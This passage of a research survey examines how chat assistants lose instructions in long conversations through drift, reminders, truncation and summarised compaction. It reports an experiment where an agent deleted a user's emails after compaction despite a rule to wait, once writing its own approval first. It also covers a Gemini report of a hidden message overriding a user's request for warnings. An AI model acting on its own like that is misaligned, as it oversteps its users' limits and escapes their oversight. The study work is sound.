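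The evidence for the equilibrium itself is weaker. Dongre and colleagues estimated D* by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence at each turn. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although the text describes a consistent fall. The reported rank correlations are all consistent with a sample of seven points, the number of steps between turns in an eight-turn conversation, so each line was probably fitted to very little data.

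The fitted slopes are also a problem for the equilibrium interpretation. For the 70B model, b is about −1, which pure noise around a constant average would produce without any force pulling the model back. For the 8B model with reminders, b is −2.44. At that value, each departure from equilibrium would be followed by a larger one in the opposite direction, so the conversation would never settle. The results support only the simpler observation that divergence didn't keep climbing over these short conversations.

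In the ADHD experiment, by contrast, the score was still falling at message 28. This may be because a customer service agent keeps asking about the order, which brings the customer's goal back into the conversation, whereas the student's friend never restated the persona. Neither study tested this.

### When repeating a rule helps or hurts

Rules that a program can check give a cleaner test than ratings of a persona. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, used instructions such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. Five turns before the end of a conversation, they planted one reply that broke the rule, then repeated the rule whenever the model broke it. In conversations of 50 turns, this raised compliance from 32% to 76% for Gemma2 27B, but only from 58% to 61% for the smaller Gemma 7B. The smaller model got better at following style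 rules and slightly worse at following the others, many of which forbid certain words.

The assistant's earlier replies affected compliance more than the instruction's position did. When those replies had all followed the rule, the smaller models tended to follow it even if the instruction was missing from the input, but compliance was poor when the replies had all broken it. Earlier replies therefore act as examples that can counteract a reminder, and a long conversation contains more of them.

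Repeated reminders can also cause mistakes in long tasks. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger task with 400 easy steps. The model had to count records, add two numbers and flag any record it had seen before. Repeating the full rules before every step led to mistakes in flagging duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. A longer block of irrelevant text had little effect on duplicate flagging, so length alone doesn't explain those mistakes. The irrelevant text did make the model lose count in all 20 runs, which never happened without it.

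A short, exact reminder worked much better. When Serval planted a wrong count in the model's history, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. With a reminder restating the correct count before each step, it recovered within two steps every time. The evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, but it suggests that operators should test how a reminder affects the rest of the work as well as the behaviour it targets.

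### Restoring a manner and changing it

The reminders discussed so far mostly repeat a role, goal or rule that the model already had. A safety reminder may instead change the assistant's manner, asking for behaviour that neither the opening instructions nor the user requested. The same measurement can then show more drift or less, depending on the baseline. In the memoir example, the woman asked for a grumpy newspaper editor. If the assistant follows a reminder to be neutral and professional, drift increases relative to her request but decreases relative to the operator's wishes. In the equilibrium model, the result depends on which of the two instructions the reference model receives.

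The two tasks may also differ in difficulty. A reminder at turn 60 to drop a playful tone contradicts 59 playful replies, and the results on checkable rules suggest that this matters. But a sober manner may be closer to the model's trained default than a distractible student's is, and so easier to produce. The experiments on personas and rules can't show which task is harder. Except in the ledger task, they also used conversations of 50 turns or fewer, and in the ADHD and customer service simulations the model played a human rather than an assistant.

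The closest test of a reminder that changes an assistant's manner comes from Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*. They built simulated users from the posts of Reddit users who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia or hallucinations. The simulated users talked to GPT-5 and two smaller models for 34 turns. A classifier scored how closely the simulated user's language resembled delusion-related posts, from 0 to 1. In one condition, the assistant received the latest score before each reply.

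Without the score, the assistants tended to build on the user's premises, and delusion-related language increased. Adding the score made them more cautious, and they stopped encouraging the ideas. The slope of the user's score went from +0.021 to −0.019 with GPT-5 and also turned negative with the other two models. Inserted text can evidently change an assistant's manner enough to alter the course of a conversation, at least when a language model plays the user.

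However, Shimgekar and colleagues supplied the score from the start and updated it at every turn, whereas the Claude app's reminder presumably arrives late and has fixed wording. They also report the intervention's results only for simulated users with a history of such posts. The complaint about the Claude app comes largely from people who say they were fine, and the experiment doesn't show how an assistant would treat such people if the classifier scored them too high.

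Safety warnings can affect actions as well as conversation. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared agents with and without an explicit warning in their prompts, and the warning reduced unsafe actions for most models. The effect varied with the type of risk, and the Claude models had little room to improve because they rarely acted unsafely even without the warning.

No published experiment appears to have tested the wording of Anthropic's long_conversation_reminder with and without a long history. The evidence consists of users' accounts. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem*, for example, describes Claude turning from a collaborator into a hostile critic. Such accounts can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the 60 or 80 turns before it.

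A direct test would need at least four conditions: a short and a long conversation, each with and without the reminder. If Claude became equally critical in both conversations once the reminder was added, the reminder's wording would be the cause. Criticism in the long conversation even without the reminder would instead be due to the history. The reminder might also have a stronger effect after a long history than after a short one, which only a design with all four conditions could detect.

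It would also need a neutral text of the same length, since any 500-word insertion might disturb the conversation. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange into coding sessions, which brought back the usual assistant manner, but a placebo with no persona did just as well on new tests of output format.

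## How earlier turns are cut without a summary

Reminders make the model's input longer. Once the input outgrows the space available, the operator has to end the chat or leave something out, most simply by truncating the history. The operator's rule for what to drop determines which of the user's requests still reach the model.

### The token budget

The context window has to hold the reply as well as the input, and OpenAI also counts any reasoning the model writes before it answers. A request therefore fits only if

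S + H + M + R ≤ W

where W is the window, S the operator's fixed text, H the earlier turns, M the new message, and R the space reserved for the reply and its reasoning. Truncation shrinks H until the inequality holds. The most common rule keeps the latest exchanges, an exchange being a user message and the reply to it:

1. Subtract S, M and R from W to get the budget for history.
2. Start from the latest completed exchange and work backwards, keeping each one while the total stays within the budget.
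3. Stop at the first exchange that doesn't fit, and leave out that one and everything older.
4. Send the system prompt, the kept exchanges in their original order, and the new message.

Suppose the window is 8,000 tokens, the system prompt and the reply take up 2,000, and each exchange takes 400. The remaining 6,000 tokens hold 15 exchanges, including the current one. Exchange 1 drops out at exchange 16, and each new exchange removes the next oldest, so an instruction lasts for 15 exchanges no matter when the user gave it. At exchange 30, the model receives only exchanges 16 to 30.

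Exchanges in real conversations vary more in length. If a pasted document brings exchange 20 to 3,000 tokens, eight older exchanges drop out at once. The document drops out at exchange 28, and because step 3 stops there, 2,800 tokens of the budget are left unused. A product could instead skip the oversized exchange and continue backwards. An instruction from exchange 15, which had disappeared at exchange 23, would then return at exchange 28, so the assistant would seem to the user to forget a request and later remember it.

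The operator's insertions use the same budget. If a 700-token reminder stayed attached to every message, the window in this example would hold 5 exchanges instead of 15.

R is hard to set because nobody knows beforehand how long the model will reason. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) describe software that by default reserves 4,096 tokens for the reply and another 512 as a margin, which leaves 44,821 tokens for input in a window of 49,429. They ran a 27-billion-parameter model on programming tasks in this window without shortening the history. In 102 of 200 sessions, the model's reasoning used up the rest of the window, while only 2 sessions ended because the conversation had grown too long. The median input at the last successful step was 17,800 tokens. An operator who wants reliable answers from a reasoning model may therefore have to cut the history long before it approaches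 the advertised limit.

### Choosing what to drop

Keeping only recent exchanges removes the opening of a conversation, where people often explain what they want. A second rule also keeps the first message or exchange. VG and PS use a version of this rule in their tests, keeping the system prompt and the message that sets the task. The rule suits an agent whose first message contains the whole assignment.

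In a chat, keeping the first exchange while cutting later ones can bring back an instruction that the user has cancelled. Suppose the user asks for British spelling in exchange 1 and changes to American in exchange 6. With the same 15-exchange window, the change drops out at exchange 20 but the original request stays. The assistant then goes back to British spelling and appears to ignore a correction it had followed for 14 exchanges.

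Cost also affects how much an operator drops at a time. Because of caching, dropping a large batch and letting the history fill up again is cheaper than removing one old exchange with every message. But the assistant then loses several of the user's instructions at once, and any change in its manner will probably be more abrupt.

### Clearing tool results and old reasoning

Another approach keeps the dialogue and removes bulky material around it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes two such settings, which developers can turn on in a beta version of the API.

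One method clears old tool results, such as files and search results that Claude has already used. By default, clearing starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens. It removes the oldest results first and keeps the last three tool uses. Claude still receives its original tool requests, such as a request to open a file, with a placeholder noting that the contents were removed. Developers can exempt particular tools, or set a minimum amount to clear so that each clearing saves enough tokens to justify losing the cache.

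The other setting clears reasoning from earlier replies. At its default value, it removes all of that reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. The context still contains Claude's earlier answers, but it may no longer include the reasons Claude rejected an alternative.

Anthropic's servers make these edits after the developer's program sends the conversation and before it reaches Claude. The program keeps the full history, so the developer's log doesn't show what Claude actually received. However, the API reports how many tool results and tokens it cleared. Developers can also get a token count in advance, and in Anthropic's example clearing reduces the input from 70,000 tokens to 25,000. A researcher who saves these reports and the settings should be able to work out what was removed.

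Clearing tool results is less likely to remove a user's standing instructions than dropping whole turns, because the user's own messages stay. Claude would still have a request to talk like a grumpy newspaper editor, but it might lose the rules in a publisher's style guide that it had opened with a tool. Clearing can also add hidden text. If the developer gives Claude a memory tool for saving notes, Claude receives an automatic warning to save important information as the conversation approaches the threshold for clearing.

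### What ChatGPT does at the limit

ChatGPT's context window depends on the user's plan and the type of model. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* listed 16,000 tokens for the fast Instant model on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. The reasoning model had 400,000 on Pro and 256,000 on other paid plans. Half of the 256,000 was for output, which left 128,000 for input.

OpenAI's *Pricing* gave a different figure for Instant on the free plan that month, 27,000 tokens, and estimated that this left room for about 12 pages of input. OpenAI says that system instructions, memories and reasoning share the window, and that the space for input can change with the features in use. The point where old turns stop fitting may therefore move during a conversation.

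Some chats stop when they reach a length limit. In *Issue with Conversation Duration Limit*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users quote a notice that begins "You've reached the maximum length for this conversation" and suggests starting a new chat. The Korean outlet Digital Today reports that OpenAI has not published a figure for that maximum.

It is less clear what happens before a chat stops. If a free chat exceeds its 27,000-token window, the model can't be receiving all of it. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (2026) states that ChatGPT usually drops the earliest messages silently and never shows how full the window is. This is plausible, but AI Toolbox offers no test of it and makes a browser extension that measures the window. OpenAI writes only that ChatGPT "manages a shared context window", partly to track the conversation and retrieve relevant information.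 Its current guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, doesn't give window sizes or a rule for old messages.

Switching models partway through a chat can also change the context limit. In September, according to AI Toolbox, OpenAI's plan table gave Plus users 54,000 tokens with fast models and 256,000 with reasoning models. If a user switched to a fast model in a 100,000-token chat, at least 46,000 tokens would no longer fit. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may also switch models automatically when a user reaches a usage limit.

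### What Claude and Gemini do at the limit

According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude.ai began summarizing earlier messages in chats that approached their limit on November 24, 2025, which greatly reduced length errors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same day, so comparisons of long chats from before and after that date involve different models as well as different ways of handling the history.

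Anthropic warns that users can reach the limit even with these summaries, if their first message is very large or a system error occurs. According to Anthropic's *Understand Claude error messages*, they then see an error stating that the message will exceed the chat's length limit, with a suggestion to use smaller files or start a new conversation. Users without automatic summaries presumably get the same error, but Anthropic doesn't say so, or explain when Claude.ai would drop the oldest material instead.

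In April 2026, Google listed Gemini's context window as 32,000 tokens without a subscription, 128,000 on AI Plus and a million on its two higher plans. In November, Google still advertised the million-token window in *Get more out of Gemini*. Google warns that replies may miss some of the content if a user exceeds the window, but doesn't explain which content is dropped first. It promises to notify users when they approach their usage limits, but mentions no such notice for the window.

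Some Gemini users think the chat app forgets far sooner than these figures imply. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reported one user's estimate of about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Google had not answered the outlet's questions by publication. Another user, in *1M Token Context?*, estimated 150,000 to 200,000 tokens for the app. The same user found that Google's AI Studio, a tool for developers, still recalled the beginning of a conversation after more than 500,000. Two estimates that differ about tenfold can't establish a limit. The contrast with AI Studio suggests that the app is more likely than the model to be causing the forgetting, although the app and AI Studio may also have used different settings.

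| Product | Published window | At the limit | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens, by plan and model type | Some chats stop; rule for older turns undisclosed | When a chat stops |
| Claude.ai, paid plan with code execution | 200,000 to 1 million, by model | Summarizes; occasionally stops | Sometimes a brief status message; an error if it stops |
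| Claude.ai, other cases | By model on paid plans | Presumably stops | An error if it stops |
| Gemini app | 32,000 to 1 million, by plan | Replies may miss content; rule undisclosed | None documented |

OpenAI and Google have not disclosed whether their apps always keep the first message, drop whole turns or parts of them, write summaries, or search the old conversation for relevant passages. They have also not disclosed how full the context window must be before any of this begins. An outsider therefore can't tell from the published window size when a particular instruction will stop reaching the model.

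Smaller products show that more openness is practical. TypingMind's *Improved window rolling context + Context Summaries* tells users that the app used to remove older messages at the context limit and now summarizes them first. Dartmouth's *How do I view the context window?* warns users of the university's chat service that older information will be "forgotten" and explains how to check the window's status under each reply.

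### Why a cut can look like a change of character

The system prompt stays in the input, but the user's earlier instructions and corrections drop out. For example, a user with the 15-exchange window might ask for blunt answers in exchange 1, correct the spelling of a sister's name in exchange 4, and get the assistant to stop suggesting cuts in exchange 9. Those messages leave the input at exchanges 16, 19 and 24. If the assistant reverts each time, the user will see it become polite, then misspell the name, then start suggesting cuts again. Each change happens because the model no longer receives one of the messages, though together they look like a steady loss of attention or goodwill.

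Tone may last longer than the other arrangements because, as Robinette and colleagues found, earlier replies act as examples. At exchange 16 the model still receives 14 blunt replies. An agreement not to suggest cuts leaves much weaker evidence, since a reply that follows it may not mention cuts at all. The assistant could therefore stop following a side constraint such as "ask before deleting" while still sounding the same, which makes the failure harder to anticipate. No published experiment appears to have compared tone with side constraints in a truncated chat.

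The assistant may also deny that an agreement existed. Unless the operator adds a placeholder, a model that receives only exchanges 16 to 30 has little evidence of earlier ones. In *Significant Context Retention Degradation After Dec 4 “Deep Think” Update*, a Gemini user described agreeing on a rule in turn 1 that strawberries are silver. By turn 16 the model described a strawberry as red, and it sometimes added that "the session records start later". The user suspected that messages were missing but couldn't confirm it.

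Once truncation has removed the user's requests, the assistant will tend to return to the manner that its training and the system prompt favour. A reminder to be neutral would have a similar effect, and so would the gradual loss of a persona caused by the conversation's length. But truncation can also hide drift. If a long, emotional conversation has drawn a model away from its usual manner, dropping most of that conversation should remove some of the cause. An assistant that seems stable in an app might be less stable if it received the whole conversation shown on the screen.

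### Truncated, full and compacted histories compared

VG and PS compared truncation with sending the full history and with compacting it. They asked 358 questions about information planted in the histories of 42 recorded sessions, which included programming work, customer service and ordinary chats. A program checked whether each answer contained the right text. They tested two small models on 239 of the questions. In those tests, "full" means a larger window than the other two conditions had.

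| Model | Full history | Truncated | Compacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion parameters | 17.6% | 24.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 54.4% | 51.5% | 57.7% |

The smallest model did better with a truncated history than with the full one, presumably because it handles long inputs badly. Losing old turns can therefore improve a weak model's answers overall, even if it makes some questions impossible to answer. The larger DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse with truncation, scoring 59.2% on the full history and 55.9% when VG and PS truncated it to 32,000 tokens. The score with compaction did not differ significantly from either.

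Compaction beat truncation by a statistically significant margin for both small models, but VG and PS work for the company that built the compaction system, and each of these results comes from a single run. The 1.2-billion-parameter model also showed no advantage in an earlier version of the test, which put the answering instruction in a different place. It scored about 25% with either method.

Besides summarizing, the system searched the old conversation and placed relevant evidence just before the question. The smallest model produced a usable summary in only 13 of 62 attempts, and in the rest the software built a simple outline without the model. The comparison shows the benefit of the whole system on questions of fact. It did not test whether a model kept a tone or obeyed a side constraint.

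In a smaller experiment, closer to the choice developers of chat products face, VG and PS tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on simulated customer-service tasks with a 10,000-token window. The model completed 45% of the tasks when they let the history grow until it overflowed, 75% when they kept only a sliding window of it, and 85% to 94% with compaction. With only 18 to 20 tasks in each condition, the differences were not statistically significant.

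## How earlier turns are replaced by a summary

Compaction replaces earlier turns with a summary, while truncation removes them entirely. The model writes the summary partway through the chat, and most users never read it. If the summary includes an instruction from the first hour, that instruction may still reach the model in the fifth, though probably not in the user's own words.

### One compaction, step by step

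Anthropic documents the procedure on its API in most detail. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a beta version from January 2026 that runs inside an ordinary request. Once a developer has turned it on, the API does four things:

1. It compares the size of the input with a trigger. The default is 150,000 tokens, and developers can choose any figure from 50,000 upwards.
2. If the input exceeds the trigger, Claude receives the conversation with a prompt that asks for a summary.
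3. The API puts the summary in a "compaction block" at the start of Claude's reply.
4. Claude writes the rest of the reply from the shortened context.

The developer's program includes the block in its next request, and the API drops every message before the block. The user message that triggered the compaction is among them, so by default it reaches Claude only through the summary from that request onwards.

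In an example from AWS's *Compaction*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Claude reads 180,000 tokens, writes a 3,500-token summary, and then replies from an input of 23,000 tokens. The other 19,500 tokens of that input are presumably the system prompt, the tool definitions and other text that compaction leaves unchanged. At the launch prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens), the summary would cost about a dollar without caching. It would make the next request 157,000 tokens shorter.

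Recall declines as the input grows, so a developer may want compaction long before the window is full. With the default trigger, a model with a million-token window gets its first summary when the window is 15% full.

The system prompt isn't part of the message history, so the operator's opening instructions keep their exact wording. The summary paraphrases the user's instructions. Reminders that the operator inserted later may also lose their exact wording, because they are among the messages being summarized. Developers can have the API pause after it produces the summary so that they can restore recent messages or important instructions before Claude continues.

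### What the summary prompt asks for

The default prompt is about 80 words long. It describes the conversation as a partial transcript of work on an initial task and instructs Claude to write down anything that would help it continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

This suits an agent that is repairing a program. In the memoir chat, the state would be the chapters already revised and the next step would be the following chapter. The woman's request for a grumpy newspaper editor and her rule that the assistant must ask before it cuts a paragraph don't fit any of the three categories. Claude may include both, since the prompt allows anything helpful, but it doesn't specifically ask for either.

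Anthropic used to supply developers with code that ran compaction in their own programs. The prompt in that code listed context to preserve, including the user's preferences or style requirements and "any promises made to the user". Anthropic now tells developers to use the server version instead, whose default prompt has no such list. Newer models may not need one, but developers who switched to the new default lost an explicit request for details that keep an assistant's manner consistent.

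Developers can write their own summary prompt, which replaces the default entirely. In Anthropic's one-sentence example, the developer asks Claude to preserve code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. A developer who copies it also removes the default prompt's request for next steps, perhaps without realizing. The maker of a companion app could instead ask for the character's description, the user's nicknames and every standing instruction word for word. Two products built on the same model may therefore lose different information, and a researcher comparing them needs both prompts.

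### Compaction on demand

Anthropic added a second version, also in beta, in September 2026 and recommends it wherever it is available. In this version, the developer's program controls when compaction happens. It sends a request for only a summary, receives the block, and puts it at the start of the history in place of the messages it summarizes.

The difference that most affects the assistant's manner is that the summary can replace just the older turns and leave the latest ones word for word. In the January version, the developer has to pause the API and reinsert the latest turns, which then lose their reasoning even on models that would otherwise keep it. The newer version can preserve this reasoning under certain conditions.

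Summarization can also run in the background while the conversation continues. Suppose a program requests a summary of turns 1 to 60 when the chat reaches turn 70, and the summary is ready at turn 73. The model still receives the full history through turn 72. A researcher who dated the change to the request would look for its effects three turns too early.

The block's text is readable, but the block carries a cryptographic signature. According to AWS, the program must return the block unchanged, and the API rejects an altered one. A researcher therefore can't delete one sentence from the block to find out whether that sentence changed the assistant's behaviour. But developers may also send a summary as an ordinary message, so the researcher could send the full summary and the edited summary as ordinary messages, one in each condition. This would prevent a difference in format from affecting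 the comparison.

The API sometimes returns an empty response instead of a summary. This happens if a classifier, which screens any custom instructions before Claude receives them, flags those instructions, or if Claude refuses to write the summary or runs out of space while writing it. The developer's software then has to continue without a summary. If it drops the oldest turns, the chat is truncated, and a user would have no obvious way to know.

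Tool changes survive more reliably than anything the user wrote. If the developer added or withdrew tools during the summarized turns, the block lists the net changes and the API reapplies them exactly. A user's instruction to ask before deleting survives only if Claude mentions it in the summary.

### OpenAI's encrypted version

OpenAI gives developers three ways to compact a conversation. They can set a token threshold that triggers compaction (200,000 in its examples), request compaction at a chosen moment, or send the whole history to a separate service that returns a shorter one. In each case the result includes an encrypted item, which OpenAI's *Compaction* describes as carrying "key prior state and reasoning". The separate service can also return some of the original items unchanged, which developers can still read.

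OpenAI's Codex originally used readable summaries. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) writes that users once had to type a command to start compaction. The model then summarized the conversation under Codex's own instructions, and its summary became the new input. Codex now calls OpenAI's separate service automatically when the conversation passes a limit. According to Bolin, who works at OpenAI, the encrypted content preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the original conversation. Bolin doesn't specify what this means. It could be an ordinary summary with some of the model's private reasoning added, or something that isn't text.

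The encryption hides the item's contents from everyone except OpenAI, whose servers have to make them available to the model. Encryption may benefit the user, since the item can include reasoning that OpenAI wouldn't release as plain text, and the model may continue its work better as a result.

Encrypting the summary makes two different failures hard for a researcher to tell apart. Suppose an assistant has been following a rule to ask before it deletes files, and stops asking after a compaction. If a readable summary omits the rule, compaction probably lost it. If the summary includes the rule, the model received it and didn't follow it. The researcher also can't check whether an encrypted summary describes the user as upset, or repeats a hidden reminder that was supposed to be temporary.

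Behavioural tests can partly show what the encrypted item preserves. A program can save the item and send it again, so a researcher could start a hundred continuations from the same compacted history. Half could ask the model which standing instructions apply, and half could give it a file to tidy up. If the model nearly always states a rule against deleting files when asked, but deletes the file when tidying, compaction probably didn't lose the rule. If the model fails to state the rule, the result is harder to interpret, because the item might still contain it.

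After automatic compaction, OpenAI's API restates the latest reasoning effort and output format that the developer chose during the conversation. Developers who request compaction themselves have to send those settings again. If a program omits this step, the model could return to a lower effort level, and the user might blame the length of the chat for the hastier answers.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the compaction method themselves. *Compaction*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes several methods available in Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool. The recommended setting uses the model provider's own compaction if there is one and otherwise has a model write a summary. This is convenient for long tasks but complicates comparisons between models. One model might continue from an encrypted item and another from a readable summary, so a difference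 in how well they kept a persona might come from the compaction method. Using the summary method for every model removes most of this difference in method. Inspect also keeps the complete history, so researchers can compare each summary with the messages it replaced.

### Compaction in the Claude app

When the Claude app began compacting chats in November 2025, Anthropic promised that long conversations would no longer "hit a wall". Anthropic announced the API version with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Because the app's version came first, it may use a different summary prompt from the one Anthropic publishes for developers.

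Anthropic hasn't disclosed the app's exact trigger either, saying only that compaction happens when a chat approaches the limit. The trigger may vary between products. In Claude Cowork, Claude Sonnet 5 compacts at 500,000 tokens, although its context window is a million tokens.

| | Anthropic API, January 2026 | Anthropic API, September 2026 | OpenAI API | Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Input passes a set size | A request from the developer | Either of these | Chat nears its limit |
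| Recent turns in original wording | If the developer reinserts them | Optional | Some items may remain | Undisclosed |
| Who can read the summary | The developer | The developer, who can't alter the block | Nobody outside OpenAI | No documented way for users |

Apart from the occasional status message, the user may notice only that a long chat uses up more of the plan's allowance. Anthropic says that Claude can still refer to the full history, but doesn't explain how. Code execution must be turned on, possibly because Claude opens a saved transcript as a file. In that case, Claude could recover an old instruction, but only if it inferred that the transcript might contain something relevant.

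Compaction should be rare in ordinary conversation on the newest models. At 600 tokens per exchange, as in the memoir example, a million-token window holds more than 1,600 exchanges, and a 200,000-token window holds about 320. Large files and search results fill the window much faster, and the app may compact well before it is full. Still, if an assistant's tone changes after 40 short messages, compaction is an unlikely cause, and a reminder or the conversation itself is a better first guess.

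### When compaction was switched off

Anthropic has posted at least two notices of problems with compaction. *Compaction is having issues* (2026), on the outage-tracking site IsDown, records an incident on January 15 that lasted about ten hours. On February 5 Anthropic posted *Conversation compaction temporarily disabled on claude.ai*. According to the timeline in IsDown's copy (2026), that incident lasted about five hours.

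The second notice confirms that compaction is a separate part of the service that Anthropic can turn off while the rest of the app keeps running, so the same model could receive a summary in a long chat one day and none the next. The notice doesn't explain the fault or what happened to chats that reached the limit in the meantime. They may have stopped with a length error, as they would have before compaction existed.

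Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 the same day, February 5. Someone who continued a very long chat that afternoon to try the new model may have been using an app without compaction, and would have had no reason to suspect it unless they checked the status page.

### Other products and a reported hidden message

Some ChatGPT users compact their chats by hand. Digital Today reports advice to ask for a summary and a starter prompt before a chat reaches its maximum length, then paste both into a new chat. It warns that subtle context from the old chat may be lost. However, the user can read this summary, correct it and add any instructions it left out.

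A product with automatic compaction can offer the same control. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* explains that users of the university's chat service can turn the feature on or off, choose how full the context window must be before it starts, and view and edit the resulting summary.

One good reason for a product to hide a summary is that the model writes it from the effective context, which includes text the user was never meant to read. Under a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to the programs people use them in, agents should leave out a summary if it could reveal such text. Summarizing this text could also make a temporary reminder permanent. If an operator's note to be formal is in the input when the model writes the summary, the model might record that the conversation should be formal, and the instruction would remain after the note was gone.

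In *Truncating warnings*, a post on Google's developer forum, Tommy_Medal describes giving Gemini, in Google's coding tool Antigravity, a standing instruction to warn when it started to lose old messages. The warnings didn't come. When asked why, Gemini replied that the system replaces old history with a summary in a hidden message, which ends with the order "DO NOT ACKNOWLEDGE THIS CHECKPOINT MESSAGE". Gemini said this order took priority over the user's request.

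The post shows that the user got no warning and that Gemini gave this explanation. It doesn't establish that the hidden message exists, because the only evidence is the model's account of its own input. The reply on the forum only explained how to report a bug. A better test would be to ask Gemini the same question in many chats, some long enough to have a summary and some too short. Its account would be more credible if it repeated the same wording in the long chats and never used it in the short ones.

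If the message is real, it may have an innocent purpose. A model that receives a summary in the middle of a task might discuss the summary instead of continuing the work. The instruction would prevent that, but it would also stop the model from giving the one notice this user had asked for.

### From dialogue to description

A summary changes the form of the conversation as well as its length. The sample summaries in AWS's guide begin with phrases such as "The user is building a Python web scraper". They describe in the third person what was originally a request to Claude and Claude's reply.

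Suppose the woman with the memoir is using a product that compacts the whole conversation, including turn 2. After sixty replies in the voice of a grumpy newspaper editor, the model might summarize her two requests from that turn as "The user likes a gruff editorial tone and wants to approve cuts." That summary is fair, but it turns an instruction into a preference and leaves out that the editor works at a newspaper. An assistant could also follow the new wording and still cut a paragraph before asking for approval, which she had tried to prevent.

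Compaction also removes the sixty replies, including their complaints about adverbs and a running joke about her uncle's boat. Without these examples to follow, the model should lose some of the voice even if the summary describes it well. Truncation may remove the rule about cuts before the tone fades, but after a full compaction the rule may remain in some form while the tone becomes blander all at once. Keeping the last ten turns word for word would make this change less abrupt.

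Like truncation, compaction can remove a cause of drift, such as fifty turns of agreement with somebody's theory. But the summary could make the drift worse by recording that the user and the assistant "established" the theory, because the model would then receive the conclusion without the doubtful steps that led to it.

A summary can also make it less clear who gave an instruction. In Anthropic's January version, the compaction block is part of an assistant message, so a rule the user typed appears in text labeled as the model's. The September version lets developers put the block at the start of either a user message or an assistant message. A developer could fairly easily test whether this placement changes how Claude treats the rule, by moving the block and keeping the summary the same.

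### Summaries of summaries

A very long chat goes through compaction more than once. With the default trigger and the sizes in AWS's example, each compaction leaves 23,000 tokens in the input, and the next one comes after another 127,000. A chat that produced a million tokens of messages would go through seven compactions, or 36 with the lowest trigger of 50,000 tokens.

The second summary normally draws on the first one instead of the original messages. Inspect's summary method works this way, for example. It looks for an existing summary and starts from there. Anything that the first summary omitted is therefore unavailable to the second, unless somebody has mentioned it again. If a detail has the same chance q of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving k of them is

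P = qᵏ

If q, the chance that an instruction survives one compaction, were 90% (a figure chosen only for illustration), an instruction from the first message would have a 48% chance of surviving seven compactions and a 2% chance of surviving 36. The real decline is probably less steep. An instruction is much easier to notice in a summary of 3,500 tokens than it was among 150,000, so most losses are likely to happen at the first compaction. Even when the instruction survives, its wording may keep changing in later compactions.

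Developers can avoid this by saving the original messages and having the model summarize those again each time, as long as they fit in the window. With a million-token window and a trigger of 150,000 tokens, that would work for the first several compactions, although each would cost more than the last.

Mistakes can persist in the same way. If the first summary records that the woman approved removing a chapter when she was only considering it, the error may pass into every later summary, because the model no longer receives her original message. She can correct it only if she notices, and her correction will also be summarized the next time the chat fills up.

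## What summaries lose

Researchers can test compaction by planting an instruction in a long history, having a model summarize the history, and checking whether the summary keeps the instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this with side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average.

### The inbox experiment

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described telling an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watching it rapidly delete the contents of an inbox. Wang and colleagues set up a similar situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a mailbox of 460 emails. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool required no approval, so this instruction was the only safeguard.

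The mailbox held about 157,000 tokens. When the context passed 100,000, the model summarized it, and a scripted user who never authorized a deletion then told the agent to continue. Wang and colleagues produced 20 summaries this way and ran five sessions from each, using a different phrase to continue each time, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, 5 of which kept the constraint, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be.

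Restating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. The missing instruction therefore explains only some of the deletions. Compaction may also have changed the task, since one summary described it as deleting promotional and spam emails when the user had asked only for suggestions. No comparison group continued with the full history, so the agent might have started deleting some emails at that stage even without compaction.

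### How often summaries kept the constraint

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints of five kinds.

| Kind | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the assistant may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or record | Keep my phone number out of all files |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
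| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use only bullet points |

The researchers added each constraint to the user's first message in 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens, split equally among ChatGPT chats, records of agents using tools, and long research tasks. A judge model, GPT-5.4, decided whether a reader of the summary alone could still recover the constraint as a rule for the session. It agreed with a human on all 50 summaries that both checked.

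| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's default prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
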